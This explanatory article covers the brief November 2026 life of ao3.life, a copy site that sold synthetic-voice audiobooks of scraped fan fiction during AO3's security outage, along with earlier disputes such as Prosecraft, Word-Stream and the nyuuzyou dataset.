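# The closure of ao3.life, a site that sold AI-narrated fan fiction, in November 2026

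## What happened, and what fan fiction and AO3 are

ao3.life was a website that republished fan fiction (stories by fans that use the characters or settings of existing works) without the writers' permission, and sold audiobooks of those stories read by a synthetic voice. It appeared on Sunday 1 November 2026, three days after Archive of Our Own (AO3), the free online library where the writers had posted their work, went offline because of a security incident. The copy site had no connection with AO3 beyond the borrowed name. It closed on Monday evening, about a day after it opened. Writers were angry that a stranger had taken stories they gave away, put a price on a version of them, and done it while they could not log in to AO3 to hide or delete anything. Ganesh, in *An apology from Ganesh*, the page that replaced the site, gave his age as 17 and wrote that he had handled over 2,000 removal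 requests, meaning messages that ask a site to take a work down. He is the only source for that number and for most other figures about the site.

In the headline *Website Selling ‘AI Slop Audiobooks’ Shuts Down Following Fierce Backlash From Authors* (Wright, 2026), "authors" means people who write fan fiction, usually unpaid. "AI slop" is a dismissive name for low-quality material made in bulk with AI, and the phrase "AI slop audiobooks" comes from Ganesh's own apology. The audiobooks used text-to-speech, software that reads written text aloud in a synthetic voice.

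Ganesh used AI agents to scrape the stories. Scraping means copying material from websites in bulk with software, and AI agents are AI models that use software tools to carry out tasks with many steps. Cole (2026), in *Vibe Coded AO3 Clone Site Down After Fanfic Authors Buried It*, described the site as vibe-coded, which means built by telling an AI model what one wants and letting it write the code. Ganesh wrote that he made the site alone and that agents collected and removed stories, but he did not say how he produced the code.

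### Fan fiction and the custom of giving it away

People wrote fan fiction, or fic, long before the internet existed. After Arthur Conan Doyle killed off Sherlock Holmes in 1893, readers wrote and published unauthorised stories about the detective, as Macy recounts in *Fandom's lighthouse in a sea of censorship*. The present-day community goes back at least to the 1960s, when Star Trek fans printed their stories in home-made magazines called zines. A story may continue the adventures of Captain Kirk and Mr. Spock, or move them to a different setting where Kirk is a barista and Spock is a vet.

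Fans normally share these stories for free, partly out of legal caution, as Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado Boulder, explains in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. US copyright law allows some unlicensed uses of a protected work as "fair use", and one factor in the test is the effect on the market for the original, so fans have hoped that never selling their stories would keep them within fair use.

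The other part is social. Fiesler describes fan communities as a gift economy, in which people give work to one another and expect appreciation in return. Readers thank writers with comments, recommendations and praise. The legal scholar Rebecca Tushnet calls this "payment in credit", and it makes plagiarism one of the worst things a fan can do. According to the media scholar Francesca Coppa, many people write their first story as thanks for the ones they have read.

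The social objection to selling fan fiction seems strong even when copyright is not at issue. E. L. James first posted *Fifty Shades of Grey* free of charge, as a *Twilight* story called *Master of the Universe*, then changed the characters' names and sold it. Fiesler considers the finished novel so different from *Twilight* that copyright is almost certainly not an issue. Fans were still furious that James had taken a gift back from the community and sold it without acknowledging the readers whose comments had helped to shape it. FanLib, a company that venture capitalists founded in 2007 to make money from other people's fan fiction, met a swift backlash and shut down by 2008. The fan studies scholar Karen Hellekson argued that its founders had misread "community" as "commodity".

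This history helps explain why ao3.life's promise to give writers 91% of the profits from their audiobooks did so little to calm anyone. A writer who took the money would have been selling fan fiction, something fans avoid by custom and out of legal caution. The offer did nothing about consent, since the stories were already on sale when the writers heard of it. One Reddit user whom Wright quoted called the site a "huge violation of trust, consent" and also objected to feeding writers' work to an AI system, which a revenue share would not resolve either.

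The custom has never been universal. In a post explaining its ban on commercial activity, AO3 (2025) acknowledged that many people now choose to earn money from their creative work, and that advertising for paid work often appears on the site despite the ban. Some writers withdraw popular stories to publish them commercially, as James did. Other fans may disapprove, but in those cases the writers themselves choose to sell their stories.

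### Archive of Our Own

AO3 came out of the same quarrels over who should control fan fiction. In 2007, the year of FanLib, a Russian company bought LiveJournal, a blogging service where many fans posted their stories, and changes to the site's policies and design made many of them feel unwelcome. AO3's *Terms of Service FAQ* describes a wider pattern in which commercial sites allowed fan fiction while they needed users, then banned some kinds of it. Fans concluded that they had to "own the servers". They set up a nonprofit, the Organization for Transformative Works (OTW), to run their own archive, and some of them learned to code to build it. AO3 had 347 accounts and 6,598 works at its public launch in 2009, according to AO3 (2026), a post marking the end of its long test phase. It has since become "the dominant platform for publishing fanfiction in the Western world", according to Boyd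 (2020) in *The Archive of Our Own and the Stakes of Publishing Fanfiction*.

Volunteers do nearly all the work. They write the code, answer complaints and sort the tags, or labels, that make the collection searchable. OTW also uses donations to pay contractors for some help. Its legal committee includes lawyers and law professors who are also fans, including Fiesler. The site is free to use, carries no advertising and does not sell user data.

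AO3 strictly bans commercial activity. Users may not link to a shop, tip jar or crowdfunding page anywhere on the site, including in comments and profiles. They also break the rule if they write a note such as "Thanks for the coffee!", which hints at a donation, or mention what someone bid for a story in a charity auction. Volunteers first ask the writer to edit the work, and delete it if the writer refuses. Repeated breaches can lead to a permanent ban.

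OTW has a similar policy on outsiders who build on AO3. It has never made a mobile app, but AO3 says in a notice that it accepts unofficial apps if they are clearly labelled as unofficial, don't use its logos and don't charge users. AO3 therefore doesn't object to software just because it helps people read its stories. ao3.life charged for its audiobooks and used AO3's name in its web address.

Reports in November 2026 disagreed about the size of the archive. The number of registered users is fairly clear. AO3 (2026) announced the 11 millionth in June, four months after the 10 millionth, and its front page showed 12 million by late October. On 3 November, Cole put the number of works at nearly 18.5 million, and Wright put it at just under 19 million. The Associated Press, in *Fans cheer as popular online platform for spinoff stories nears full return* (2026), repeated OTW's June statement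 that the total was approaching 18 million. These figures probably differ mostly because some were older than others. AO3's front page showed 17.81 million works in late June and 18.82 million in late October, an increase of about a million in four months. The October count is the best one for the eve of the outage.

### Downloads, locks and deletion

Every story on AO3 has a download button that gives the reader a complete copy in one of five formats. One of these is EPUB, a standard e-book format, which ao3.life used. Readers download stories for many ordinary reasons, such as preferring an e-reader or needing the text in a more accessible form, as Minkel (2026) notes in *The AO3 Outage Exposed Fanfiction’s Deep Divisions*. The copy saved on the reader's device doesn't change if the author later rewrites the story or removes it from AO3.

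OTW has known for years that the download button is a weak point. In April 2015 a site called Ebooks Tree began charging for access to AO3 stories, and AO3 (2015) explained to worried writers that it would not abolish downloads because some readers have limited time online or only a phone. A test to keep out automated programs would also shut out some people with disabilities and some who are not fluent in English, so OTW chose to limit how many files a visitor could take and how fast. Ebooks Tree turned out to be linking to files on AO3's own servers, which allowed the volunteers to block the links. They cannot block access to copies stored on other people's machines.

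An individual writer's main protection is the archive lock, which shows a story only to logged-in users. A locked story also doesn't appear in searches by anyone without an account, according to *Restricted Work*, a page on Fanlore, OTW's wiki of fan history. In 2015 OTW warned that a determined copier could open an account for a scraping program, and in a later post about AI, AO3 promised only "some protection against large-scale scraping". According to the same post, OTW does not try to block all automated copying because search engines, academic researchers and fans who back up stories use the same techniques.

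The lock has two other limits that mattered in November. It restricts access to a story on AO3 but cannot remove copies that readers have already saved. Authors also have to log in to set it, which nobody could do once AO3 was down. Cole quoted one writer who had locked everything, found all of it on ao3.life anyway, and complained of having "0 control over any of my fics".

This control lets authors change their minds, since they can edit or delete a story on AO3 at any time. Fanlore's *Deleting Fanworks* lists many reasons for deleting. Some writers are embarrassed by early work, and some want to rewrite it or sell it. Others have more urgent reasons, such as harassment or the fear that someone will connect their pseudonym with their legal name. As an alternative to deletion, AO3 offers orphaning, which leaves the story online but permanently detaches it from the author's account. The author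 can never edit or delete it afterwards.

Fans disagree about what they owe an author who deletes their stories. Some think the author's wish should decide. Others reply that "published is published" and that readers may keep and pass on what they saved. But even the fan whom Fanlore quotes for that second view thought it wrong to put an author's deleted stories up on another website, though the fan defended trading copies privately as an old zine custom. ao3.life did what this fan objected to. While the site was still running, Parrish (2026), in *A Scam Website Is Trying To Cash In On AO3 Outage*, reported that users were finding outdated versions of their stories there, along with stories they had deleted or made private.

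### Podfic

Fans have long recorded themselves reading fan fiction aloud and shared the recordings, called podfic, for free. A Syfy column traces the practice to the 1970s and 1980s, when fans read *Doctor Who* and *Star Trek* stories onto cassette tapes, and to a 2004 LiveJournal project that recorded a popular Harry Potter story.

In *Podfic*, Riley (2020) studied recordings of stories based on the television series *Hannibal*, together with the performers' notes and listeners' comments. A podfic can last anywhere from thirty seconds to thirty hours. Usually one person reads, but some recordings have a cast, music or sound effects. Listeners often compare podfics to audiobooks, but they can hear that an amateur made the recording at home. Performers cough and sniff, and in their notes they apologise for delays caused by colds. Riley argues that this homemade quality is much of the appeal,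 because listeners feel they are in the company of another fan who loves the same story. Listeners leave comments of thanks, as they would for a written story.

Some performers read their own fiction, but many record other people's stories and ask the author's permission before sharing the recording. AO3's *Content Policy* requires permission to upload, translate or podfic someone else's work, even if the author is credited. This applies to free recordings too. Ganesh sold synthetic readings without asking, leaving authors to find out and object.

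Syfy counted nearly 22,000 podfics on AO3 when its column appeared. Even if that number has multiplied since, the great majority of the archive's 18 million works have no human reading. A person needs hours to record a long story, while text-to-speech can read any story on request. Some readers wanted that, or at least wanted their stories back in any form. According to Ganesh's own figures, 3,184 visitors answered yes when a survey on the site asked whether it made them happy, and 3,057 said no.

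## Earlier cases of authors' work copied or sold, 2023 to 2025

Before ao3.life, several projects had used writers' work without asking. Looking back after the outage, Minkel thinks the conflicts of November 2026 had been building for years. The four cases below run from August 2023 to April 2025. Word-Stream, which put AI readings of AO3 stories behind a paywall in December 2024, is by far the most similar to ao3.life.

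### Prosecraft, August 2023

Prosecraft was a website where visitors could look up a novel's word count, its use of adverbs and the passive voice, and a score for how "vivid" its language was. Hershberger (2023), in *Online Book Analyzer Taken Down After Backlash*, traced the idea to Benji Smith, founder of the word processor Shaxpir, who had estimated the length of some favourite books while writing a memoir. Smith automated the counting and launched the site in 2017. By 2023 it drew on the full text of more than 25,000 books, according to Gizmodo (2023). It published measurements and some excerpts, such as a book's "most vivid page", but did not sell the books.

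Hardly anyone objected for six years. Then, in early August 2023, a few science fiction and fantasy authors found their novels on the site and asked Smith how he had got them. He didn't answer, according to Winter Is Coming's *Prosecraft is the latest example of ripping off art for “helpful” tech* (2023). On 7 August the author Zach Rosenberg demanded on X that Smith remove a book, and the thread spread widely. The novelist Hari Kunzru found his *White Tears* on the site and posted a complaint too. Smith took the site down seven hours after Kunzru's post, Quartz reported, and apologised.

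Kunzru did not object to the analysis, according to Wired's *Why the Great AI Backlash Came for a Tiny Startup*, but strongly suspected that Smith had obtained the books without paying for them. Smith said that he had used publicly available text and denied taking it from a shadow library (an online collection of pirated books). The author Diane Urban found this hard to believe, because the site's excerpt from her book came from the climax, which nobody had published openly. Just before he closed the site, Smith made things worse by offering to remove any book whose author emailed him a link. Authors thought he should have asked before using the books (opt-in) instead of leaving them to object afterwards (opt-out). Fan fiction writers made the same complaint about Word-Stream a year later.

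Prosecraft had been online since 2017, and Plagiarism Today's *AI and the Battle Over Prosecraft* attributes the anger at it in 2023 to AI. Kunzru's post had accused the site of training an AI on stolen books. Techdirt's *The Fear Of AI Just Killed A Very Useful Tool* (2023) sided with Smith and blamed the closure on panic. That seems fair for the statistics, since an adverb count wouldn't stop anyone from reading *White Tears*. But it doesn't explain where the 25,000 full texts came from, which was Kunzru's actual complaint.

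Smith still maintained that the project was fair use. Some authors worried that he had kept the texts after closing the site, and nobody outside the project could check whether he had. They worried more after a user pointed out that he had asked in March for help training GPT-NeoX, an openly available language model.

### Bound books on Etsy, 2024

Many fans print and bind fan fiction to keep, and many writers are happy for them to do it. LovesBitca8, a popular Harry Potter fan fiction writer, let readers make a copy for themselves or as a gift, and pay a binder for materials and shipping as long as the binder made no profit. The problem was shops on Etsy, an online marketplace best known for handmade goods, that sold bound copies to anyone.

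404 Media's *Fanfiction Community Rocked By Etsy Sellers Turning Their Work Into Bound Books* put the average price of a bound copy at around $149. Listings on Etsy and Mercari ran from $40 to over $200, according to Popverse's *Fanfiction binding trend puts fanwork creators in danger*. Most covers carried the writer's AO3 username. Some sellers said they were only covering the cost of materials, while others gave no reason. One shop that sold the Harry Potter story *All the Young Dudes* dealt mainly in bamboo and rattan handicrafts. Many of the sellers who claimed to bind by hand were ordering cheap print-on-demand books and reselling them at a higher price, Minkel wrote in Fansplaining's *The Endless Appetite for Fanfiction*.

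The shops were easy to find, so authors and their readers could see what was on sale. Stories pairing Draco Malfoy with Hermione Granger were affected most. Sales had grown through 2023 as those stories became popular on TikTok, and complaints peaked in January 2024, according to Fanlore's *2024 Harry Potter Fanbinding Controversy*.

Authors reported the sellers to Etsy, mostly without success. LovesBitca8 told 404 Media that reporting had become "a drain on my time", and a writer known as Emerald Slytherin had tried and failed to get listings removed. Etsy deleted several popular shops after the 404 Media reporter sent it links to them, but new sellers kept appearing. The company said that it assessed every infringement report and that a human reviewed each one. It had processed about 99,000 such reports in 2022.

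Some writers removed their own stories instead. Onyx_and_Elm, whose most popular work had more than 1.5 million hits, withdrew everything, and fans listed over fifty deleted stories in a spreadsheet. One motive was the fear that a stranger selling a fan's story might bring it to the attention of the company that owns the characters. In early 2024 SenLinYu, whose *Manacled* was then the second most-read work on AO3, announced that it would be taken down and reworked as a commercial novel, citing the unauthorised sales. Michigan Public (2025) listed the reworked book, *Alchemised*, among that year's new novels. Readers lost free access to some of the best-loved stories in the fandom, though buyers kept their printed copies. Cole, who had written the 404 Media report, mentioned the Etsy sales again when covering the closure of ao3.life.

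### Word-Stream, December 2024

Word-Stream was a paid website and phone app that described itself as the "Netflix of audiobooks". Its "About" section told the story of Cliff Weitzman, who grew up with dyslexia and became chief executive of Speechify, a text-to-speech company.

Most of what is known about the dispute comes from people who were angry with Weitzman. The fullest account is *SO HERE IS THE WHOLE STORY (SO FAR)*, a Tumblr post by Easter Kingston, a writer of *Supergirl* stories. Fanlore's *Theft of Fanfiction Perpetrated by Cliff Weitzman, WordStream, Speechify* reproduces much of the post. Weitzman deleted his public replies, so his side survives mainly in phrases that fans copied.

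Kingston found the site by luck on the evening of Sunday 22 December 2024, when she noticed extra visitors to her story *You & Me & Holiday Wine* and searched the web for the title to see where they were coming from. The results included a copy on Word-Stream. The site didn't link to AO3, so it wasn't the source of the visitors, and she never found out what was. Word-Stream showed half of the first chapter, charged for the rest, and linked to an AI-narrated audiobook in the app. It had both of her longer stories and many others about the same two characters. One person had already complained about the site on Reddit, but few people had noticed.

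A Reddit user signed up to see the prices and found they were quoted by the day. In a recap titled *Hundred of Fics Stolen by A.I. Scraper for Profit*, J.D. Riley called the scheme deliberately obscure and said it cost far more than Netflix.

Kingston wrote that Weitzman had taken "thousands" of stories, but the figure in Riley's recap and a later petition was hundreds. Nobody seems to have counted them. Kingston guessed from the known cases that the site had selected finished works with several thousand kudos (AO3's equivalent of a "like") by writers who had been active in the past year. Another fan suspected a threshold of 50,000 hits. Either way, Word-Stream appears to have chosen popular stories, whereas ao3.life's agents took whatever they could find, including drafts.

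Many listings also had AI-generated covers, and some had AI-generated summaries. These were often wrong, and the cover of a story about two men might show a man and a woman embracing. Kingston's stories carried genre labels that she had never used. One label, "found family", was accurate, and some covers showed details that the summaries didn't mention. She concluded from this that a model had read the full text, which seems right. She also assumed that the model could now use her work to write new fiction for other users, but a model can summarise a text without being trained on it, and there is no public evidence that anyone trained a model on these stories.

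That night Kingston wrote to OTW's legal team and to Project Copy Knight, a fan effort to get stolen stories removed from YouTube channels that make money from AI audiobooks. OTW answered the next morning. Kingston found the reply understandable but disappointing. She doubted that a handful of individual takedown requests would achieve much, and a formal notice would have required her to give Weitzman her legal name. She posted on Reddit instead, and by about one o'clock that afternoon the post was spreading fast.

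Weitzman replied on Tumblr and Reddit within hours. According to the fans who quoted or summarised him, he mentioned his dyslexia and said the charges helped turn the stories into "higher quality" audiobooks. He promised a feature that would let listeners tip the writers, and said the site supported "all valid take down notices". He also apologised for "tone deaf wording" in an earlier reply.

None of this satisfied the writers. A tip would still have been payment for fan fiction, and a writer who had never heard of Word-Stream could not send it a takedown notice. One Tumblr user asked Weitzman why the arrangement was opt-out and what would happen to people who never learned that their work was there.

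Accessibility was his best argument, since some people need to hear a text read aloud. But several people who rejected it had disabilities themselves. A dyslexic writer who subscribed to Speechify pointed out that it could already read fan fiction through its browser plug-in, as well as the files AO3 lets anyone download. A blind writer called AO3 one of the most accessible sites on the internet. Kingston argued that scraping made stories less accessible overall, because frightened writers stop posting or adopt defences that interfere with screen readers.

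The argument that podfics already existed was weaker. One writer told Weitzman in her takedown request that she had recorded her own stories, and he reportedly answered that this was "extremely rare and very commendable". The reply was tactless, but he was right that few stories have a podfic, and a listener could reasonably want to hear the others. He still had no right to sell audio versions without asking the writers.

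Weitzman then deleted his replies. Kingston accused him of continuing the argument through fake accounts. When another fan asked for evidence, the answer was that the accounts were brand new and repeated his points. That is suggestive but doesn't prove who ran them.

Word-Stream went offline for several hours that afternoon. When it returned in the early evening of 23 December, less than a day after Kingston found her story, the fan fiction category was gone. Nobody announced why the site had gone down. Kingston said she didn't know whether Weitzman had switched it off or whether complaints to the web host, a flood of emails or the extra traffic had brought it down.

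People who had opened the stories in the app before the change reported that they could still read them through their reading history. The listings still came up in Google searches. Kingston wrote that Weitzman had privately told at least one person that this was only a "google cache issue" and that the listings would disappear for good by 31 December. Another fan replied that Google could go on showing a page for weeks unless the site's owner asked Google to remove it, and longer if the old address redirected to the home page, as it now did. On 15 January 2025 a petition, *Stop WordStream From Stealing Our Works*, complained that the stories were still on the company's servers and that Weitzman had blocked authors who asked him to remove them. At least one writer did get an email confirming removal after contacting him on Facebook.

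Self-published novels were also still listed, including some that their authors sold through Amazon's Kindle Unlimited. Kingston thought this could do more harm than copying the fan fiction, because those writers depended on the income.

Word-Stream closely resembled ao3.life. Both sites charged for synthetic readings of AO3 stories, proposed to give the writers some of the money, and told them to ask for removal. Ganesh closed his site altogether and published an apology under his first name, but Weitzman kept Word-Stream running without the fan fiction. Fanlore's editors wrote that he had never publicly admitted doing wrong.

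### The AO3 dataset, spring 2025

In spring 2025 a user named nyuuzyou copied about 12.6 million AO3 works and posted them as a free download on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and the datasets used to train them. Every work on AO3 has a number. In *Dataset Card for Archive of Our Own (AO3)*, nyuuzyou wrote that they went through the numbers from 1 to 63,200,000 and kept every publicly accessible work, about one number in five. Each entry held the full text, title, author's username, tags and other details. In *Archive of Our Own (AO3) Dataset*, the post announcing the upload, nyuuzyou called it their most expensive dataset so far.

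The art and writing site PaperDemon, which nyuuzyou had also scraped, warned of the scraping on 15 April. According to Fanlore's *Theft of Fanworks Perpetrated by nyuuzyou*, nyuuzyou had scraped seven sites in all. According to The Verge's *Fanfiction writers battle AI, one scrape at a time*, hundreds of angry AO3 users posted on Reddit, and someone built a search engine that let writers check by username whether the dataset included their work. Kingston and the other writers on Word-Stream had had to search for their stories one title at a time.

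The affected sites sent takedown notices, and by 23 April Hugging Face had disabled or deleted all the datasets. nyuuzyou filed an objection, and a supporter argued that OTW had no standing to complain because the writers, not the archive, own the stories. By 23 April nyuuzyou had also uploaded the data to ModelScope, a similar service based in China, and to a personal website in Russia. The ModelScope copy disappeared within hours, but the copy on the personal website stayed up.

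Hugging Face's page for the disabled dataset still shows 2,244 downloads in a month. Some of those may have been partial, but one complete copy would be enough for someone to publish the whole collection again. A catalogue of about 13 million AO3 works also remains on Hugging Face. According to yrtsk's *Archive of Our Own (AO3) Fanfiction Metadata Archive Dataset*, the catalogue contains only descriptions and identifying numbers, not the stories.

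OTW had warned its users that this could happen. Its *AI and Data Scraping on the Archive*, which Fanlore's *AI generated* dates to May 2023, described the site's defences. AO3 limits how fast visitors can request pages, with no exemption for researchers or people building datasets, and volunteers watch the traffic for signs of abusive copying. OTW had also learned that AO3 stories were in Common Crawl, a huge public collection of web pages that AI companies use for training. In December 2022 it added code to the site to ask Common Crawl to stay away, but scrapers can ignore such requests.

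Because OTW tolerates copying by search engines, researchers and fans making backups, it could not promise to keep every scraper away from public pages. It also could not remove stories from existing datasets. It advised writers to lock their work, and many did in 2025. Locking would have helped against nyuuzyou, who took only public works.

Many users who commented on the statement were unhappy with it. OTW's lawyers had told the US Copyright Office that people should be able to opt out of having their work used to train AI. One commenter replied that only opt-in would be ethical, because many writers don't know that their work has been used and some have died. Authors had made essentially the same objection to Prosecraft and Word-Stream, but here fans were making it to their own organisation.

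### How far protest worked

Smith and Weitzman gave in within hours, but only after the complaints had spread. Prosecraft had run for six years, and authors who wrote to Smith privately in its last week got no answer. The first Reddit complaint about Word-Stream went almost unnoticed. So a project that draws little attention could presumably run for a long time.

Both men had businesses to protect, which probably helped. To put pressure on Weitzman, fans wrote to him, reported Word-Stream to its domain registrar, urged people to report the app to Apple, and talked about contacting the novelist Brandon Sanderson, who they said had endorsed Speechify. The Etsy sellers had much less to lose, because a seller whose shop disappeared could open another, and an author had to persuade Etsy each time.

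Protest did much less to remove the copies. Closing a website stops the public from reading or buying there, but the operator may still have the files, and the writers cannot check. Even a cooperative operator could not have undone the damage from the AO3 dataset, because other people could already have downloaded it. Ganesh later wrote that the oldest stories on ao3.life came from an "arcane dataset from years ago", but he did not say which one.

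## AO3 goes offline and readers share copies, 29 October to 1 November 2026

AO3 went offline early on Thursday 29 October, around midnight on the west coast of the United States. At 07:13 UTC the Organization for Transformative Works (2026) wrote on its status page that the site was "down for maintenance", and at 09:03 added that the work would take at least 12 hours. *A fan fiction site got hacked. Its users are panicking* (Brown, 2026) reports that visitors to AO3 saw a page with the same explanation. *Wake Up Call* (Cole, 2026) quotes a writer who was clicking through to the next chapter of a story when the message appeared and took it as "a sign from the universe to go to bed".

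At 17:41 UTC on 29 October, OTW raised its estimate for the maintenance to around two weeks, and possibly four, without explaining why it might take that long. At 01:27 UTC on 30 October (still Thursday evening in the US), OTW wrote that it had found "evidence of a security incident" earlier that day, and it now gave two weeks as the minimum.

It isn't clear whether OTW already suspected a break-in when it first used the word "maintenance". Prada (2026) wrote in *What Happened to AO3?* that OTW took the site down to deal with a suspicious "intrusion", but "earlier today" in OTW's notice could mean before or after the shutdown.

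OTW did not update the status page again until 6 November, when it wrote that the repairs were going well and the original estimate still held. ao3.life opened and closed in the week between those two notices, while the latest official estimate was that AO3 would be offline for two to four weeks.

The autumn outage lasted 17 days, until AO3 came back on 15 November with some features missing. None of its earlier outages had lasted nearly as long. Minkel gives the previous record as about 30 hours, during an attack in July 2023. AO3 reported at the time that the site was largely unavailable from noon UTC on 10 July to 4 p.m. the next day, which is 28 hours. An outage in March 2026 may have come close to that record. OTW blamed it on an upgrade to its database software, and The Daily Dot's *Girls when ao3 is down* put it at less than two days, with a brief return in the middle.

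The 2023 attack was also simpler. It was a distributed denial-of-service attack, in which attackers send a site so much traffic that ordinary visitors can't get through. Attackers don't need to get inside the site to do this, and OTW could tell users flatly that their passwords and private information were safe, which it couldn't do in October 2026.

### What OTW disclosed about the security incident

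OTW said on 30 October that nobody had lost any stories, bookmarks or kudos. A spokesperson had also told Cole that OTW didn't expect any data loss (Cole, 2026, *Massive Fanfic Site Archive of Our Own Says It’s Going Down*).

OTW believed that nobody had stolen the user database but could not rule this out. The database may hold each user's username, email address, IP address (a number that identifies an internet connection) and hashed password, meaning one scrambled in a way that is hard to reverse. OTW warned that an attacker might still crack a weak or reused password, and advised people to change it on any other site where they used it.

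AO3 doesn't collect real names, and OTW keeps donors' details in a separate system, so neither was at risk. This mattered to people who write explicit stories under a pseudonym and don't want an employer or relative to find out. It was only partly reassuring, though, because many people's email addresses contain their names.

OTW has never stated the cause of the outage. Several sites had gone offline that week to fix a security flaw in PHP, a programming language that many websites use, and some fans assumed AO3 had done the same. An OTW representative told CNET that the incident had nothing to do with PHP because AO3 runs on different software, Ruby on Rails.

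OTW's later notices added little. On 6 November it reassured users that some notification emails they had just received were genuine. The emails had been queued since before the shutdown, and the repair work had released them. On 15 November OTW announced that a security firm was reviewing the incident, but declined to describe the changes it was making to the site. By then it had "no reason to believe" that anyone had got into the user database, but it still couldn't rule it out. In its notice of 4 December, OTW again gave no cause for the incident.

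Mel Stanfill, a professor at the University of Central Florida who has written about volunteer-run content moderation, told the Associated Press (AP) that incidents like the one at AO3 "are likely to continue to happen in the age of AI-enabled coding". Stanfill argued that AI lets people find and exploit software flaws much faster, and that even companies with billions in revenue struggle to keep up. The AP introduced this as an expert's view that AI "might have been a factor" at AO3, which goes a little further than the words it quoted, since Stanfill was describing a general trend. Stanfill volunteers for an academic journal that OTW runs but doesn't speak for the organisation. Nobody has published evidence that the AO3 attacker used AI.

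In the newsletter *diva down*, the fan fiction writer Judd (2026) recalled warning a few months earlier, before the outage, that old, volunteer-run parts of the internet don't "really stand a chance" as security gets harder. AO3 seems to fit that description, but without a stated cause it's hard to say whether paid staff would have prevented the incident.

### How readers pooled their copies

Readers had mostly joked about earlier outages. In 2023 they shared screenshots of old hand-coded fan sites and talked of "resorting" to rival archives, according to Gizmodo. In March 2026 they joked about having to read printed books or finish their homework. Minkel points out that it is easy to pretend to despair when the site will be back tomorrow. This time many people seemed really panicked, and she thinks the panic drove what followed.

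Within hours, readers who had downloaded stories put them in shared Google Drive folders, and other readers added their own. They posted links to the folders on Reddit, Discord and X, and some compiled lists of these links. Prada compared people swapping PDFs of stories to fans of the band Phish trading cassettes of its concerts.

Readers could share only files they already had, because nobody could use AO3's download button while the site was down. Some of the writers had presumably rewritten, locked or deleted those stories after the copies were made.

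Other readers turned to the Wayback Machine, the Internet Archive's collection of saved web pages, and according to Prada, their numbers began to strain the service. The Wayback Machine generally saves only what is visible without an account, so it would have missed most locked stories. The drives could have included them, because logged-in readers could download locked stories like any others.

*Avery Pushes Archive Of Our Own Ao3 Website Backlash* (Reed, 2026), which draws on interviews by Wired, reports that one of the drive projects, Archive Salvation, met criticism soon after it launched. A spokesperson replied that authors could ask for their work to be removed. Authors had rejected the same opt-out arrangement when Smith and Weitzman offered it, although the people behind Archive Salvation were trying to keep stories available during an outage. A moderator later said on TikTok that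 someone had hacked the group, and it was no longer accessible on 3 November.

A writer who goes by Selkie Myth told Cole that they would post new chapters on SpaceBattles, another fan fiction site, and copy them to AO3 later. Other writers gave readers links to their own online documents. Sufficient Velocity, a forum that hosts fan fiction, put up a banner welcoming a "big influx of guests". The commercial site Wattpad offered its support on X, and most people who replied told it to go away.

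Moving was harder for anyone in the middle of a long story. A writer called Ren had two under way, one of them a Pokémon story of 130,000 words that existed only on AO3. If Ren had posted the next chapter on Tumblr, people who found it there couldn't have read the earlier ones. The outage also began two days before the end of Kinktober, a yearly event in which writers post sexually explicit stories based on daily prompts, and it cut off people who were rushing to finish.

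### Why authors could do so little

While AO3 was offline, readers could still share stories from old files, but authors couldn't log in to lock, edit or delete their work. They also couldn't post a profile notice saying whether they minded people sharing copies.

While AO3 was offline, readers who wanted to respect an author's wishes about sharing couldn't look them up on the site or leave a comment to ask permission. If a writer used their AO3 pseudonym nowhere else, readers probably had no way to reach them. Some people may have taken an author's silence as consent.

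An author who objected had to find out that a drive existed, get the link, search the drive for their stories and persuade whoever ran it to remove them. Even if that worked, other people might already have saved the files, and the same story might be in other folders.

If AO3 had been online, writers could have told readers their wishes and prevented further downloads, though they could not have recalled the copies already in circulation. Most of the sharing would also have been pointless, because readers could have gone to the original.

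Writers also had reason to worry about their unfinished work, because AO3 automatically deletes drafts 30 days after they are created. A draft from early October would reach that limit during a four-week outage, when its author could not save it. OTW's assurance of 30 October listed works, bookmarks and kudos but did not mention drafts. On 6 November, OTW said it was working to protect them, and on 15 November it confirmed that it had paused the deletions in time and that no drafts were lost.

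### Preservation or copying without consent

There is a strong argument for saving stories, and some writers made it themselves. One told Cole that the outage was a reminder that "things can vanish in the blink of an eye", and that anyone who loved a story should consider downloading it. She planned to go back to FanFiction.net, an older archive, to save and print some old favourites. She said the ways a story can vanish include a crash, a hack and an author suddenly deciding to delete it. Many authors would not want readers to keep a story they had deleted, or at least not to share it with strangers.

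Readers could also point out that the stories had been free until Thursday morning. Anyone who hadn't saved a favourite could get it only from another reader with a copy. A collection is also safer when many people hold copies than when it is on a single site, and OTW said on 30 October that it was still in the early stages of working out what had happened.

But OTW had said on the first night that no stories were gone. If readers believed that, the drives were mostly a way to keep reading while AO3 was offline. A reader who only wanted to preserve a story had already done so by downloading it, and didn't need to share it through a public link.

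The Associated Press reported that some authors were outraged to find that readers had uploaded their work to Google Drive and other services without asking. AO3 requires permission for such uploads to its own site, and it's hard to see why an outage would change what authors were entitled to expect. The drives also cut writers off from the comments and kudos that readers normally leave. The fan studies scholar JSA Lowe told Minkel that in the first days some writers hoped readers would remember how desolate they felt the next time they could leave a comment. The discussion soon moved from the writers to where people could get the stories.

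Reed summarises a Wired interview with Avery, who took a position between the two. She has written fan fiction for about six years, lately mostly about the hockey romance *Heated Rivalry*. She doesn't mind if her stories circulate in private drives or if fans ask her for copies, but she objects to the giant libraries, partly because "one bad actor could put malware in that drive". Some readers had also messaged her demanding to know where they could now find her stories.

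Her distinction between private sharing and giant libraries seems reasonable. A reader who asks Avery for a copy gives her the chance to refuse, and a file passed between friends usually doesn't travel far. But the owner of a large public folder doesn't know who is opening it or what they will do with the contents. By Sunday 1 November, Ganesh's AI agents were collecting stories from the shared drives for ao3.life.

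## How ao3.life was built and where its stories came from

Ganesh wrote that he started work on ao3.life when he registered its domain name, about 40 hours before he answered Reddit users' questions on his apology page. The site was online for about 24 of those hours, which left at most about 16 hours to build it before it opened. He had seen readers sharing drive links and looking up stories on the Wayback Machine, and thought he could improve on that with "a nice UI and a searchbar". He also called the project partly a "nerdsnipe", slang for a technical puzzle that a programmer can't resist working on.

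The same page ends with a five-point technical breakdown, the main source for how the site worked. Ganesh didn't include the code, so outsiders can't check the details, but the parts he lists would work together. Most are free, widely used tools that a professional team might have chosen.

### Collecting, storing and serving the stories

Ganesh collected the stories with "a swarm of AI Agents controlling 40 virtual machines", which are simulated computers that run inside real ones. The agents looked for shared drives, existing scrapes and anything else that held fan fiction. With 40 machines, they could open many folders and download many files at once.

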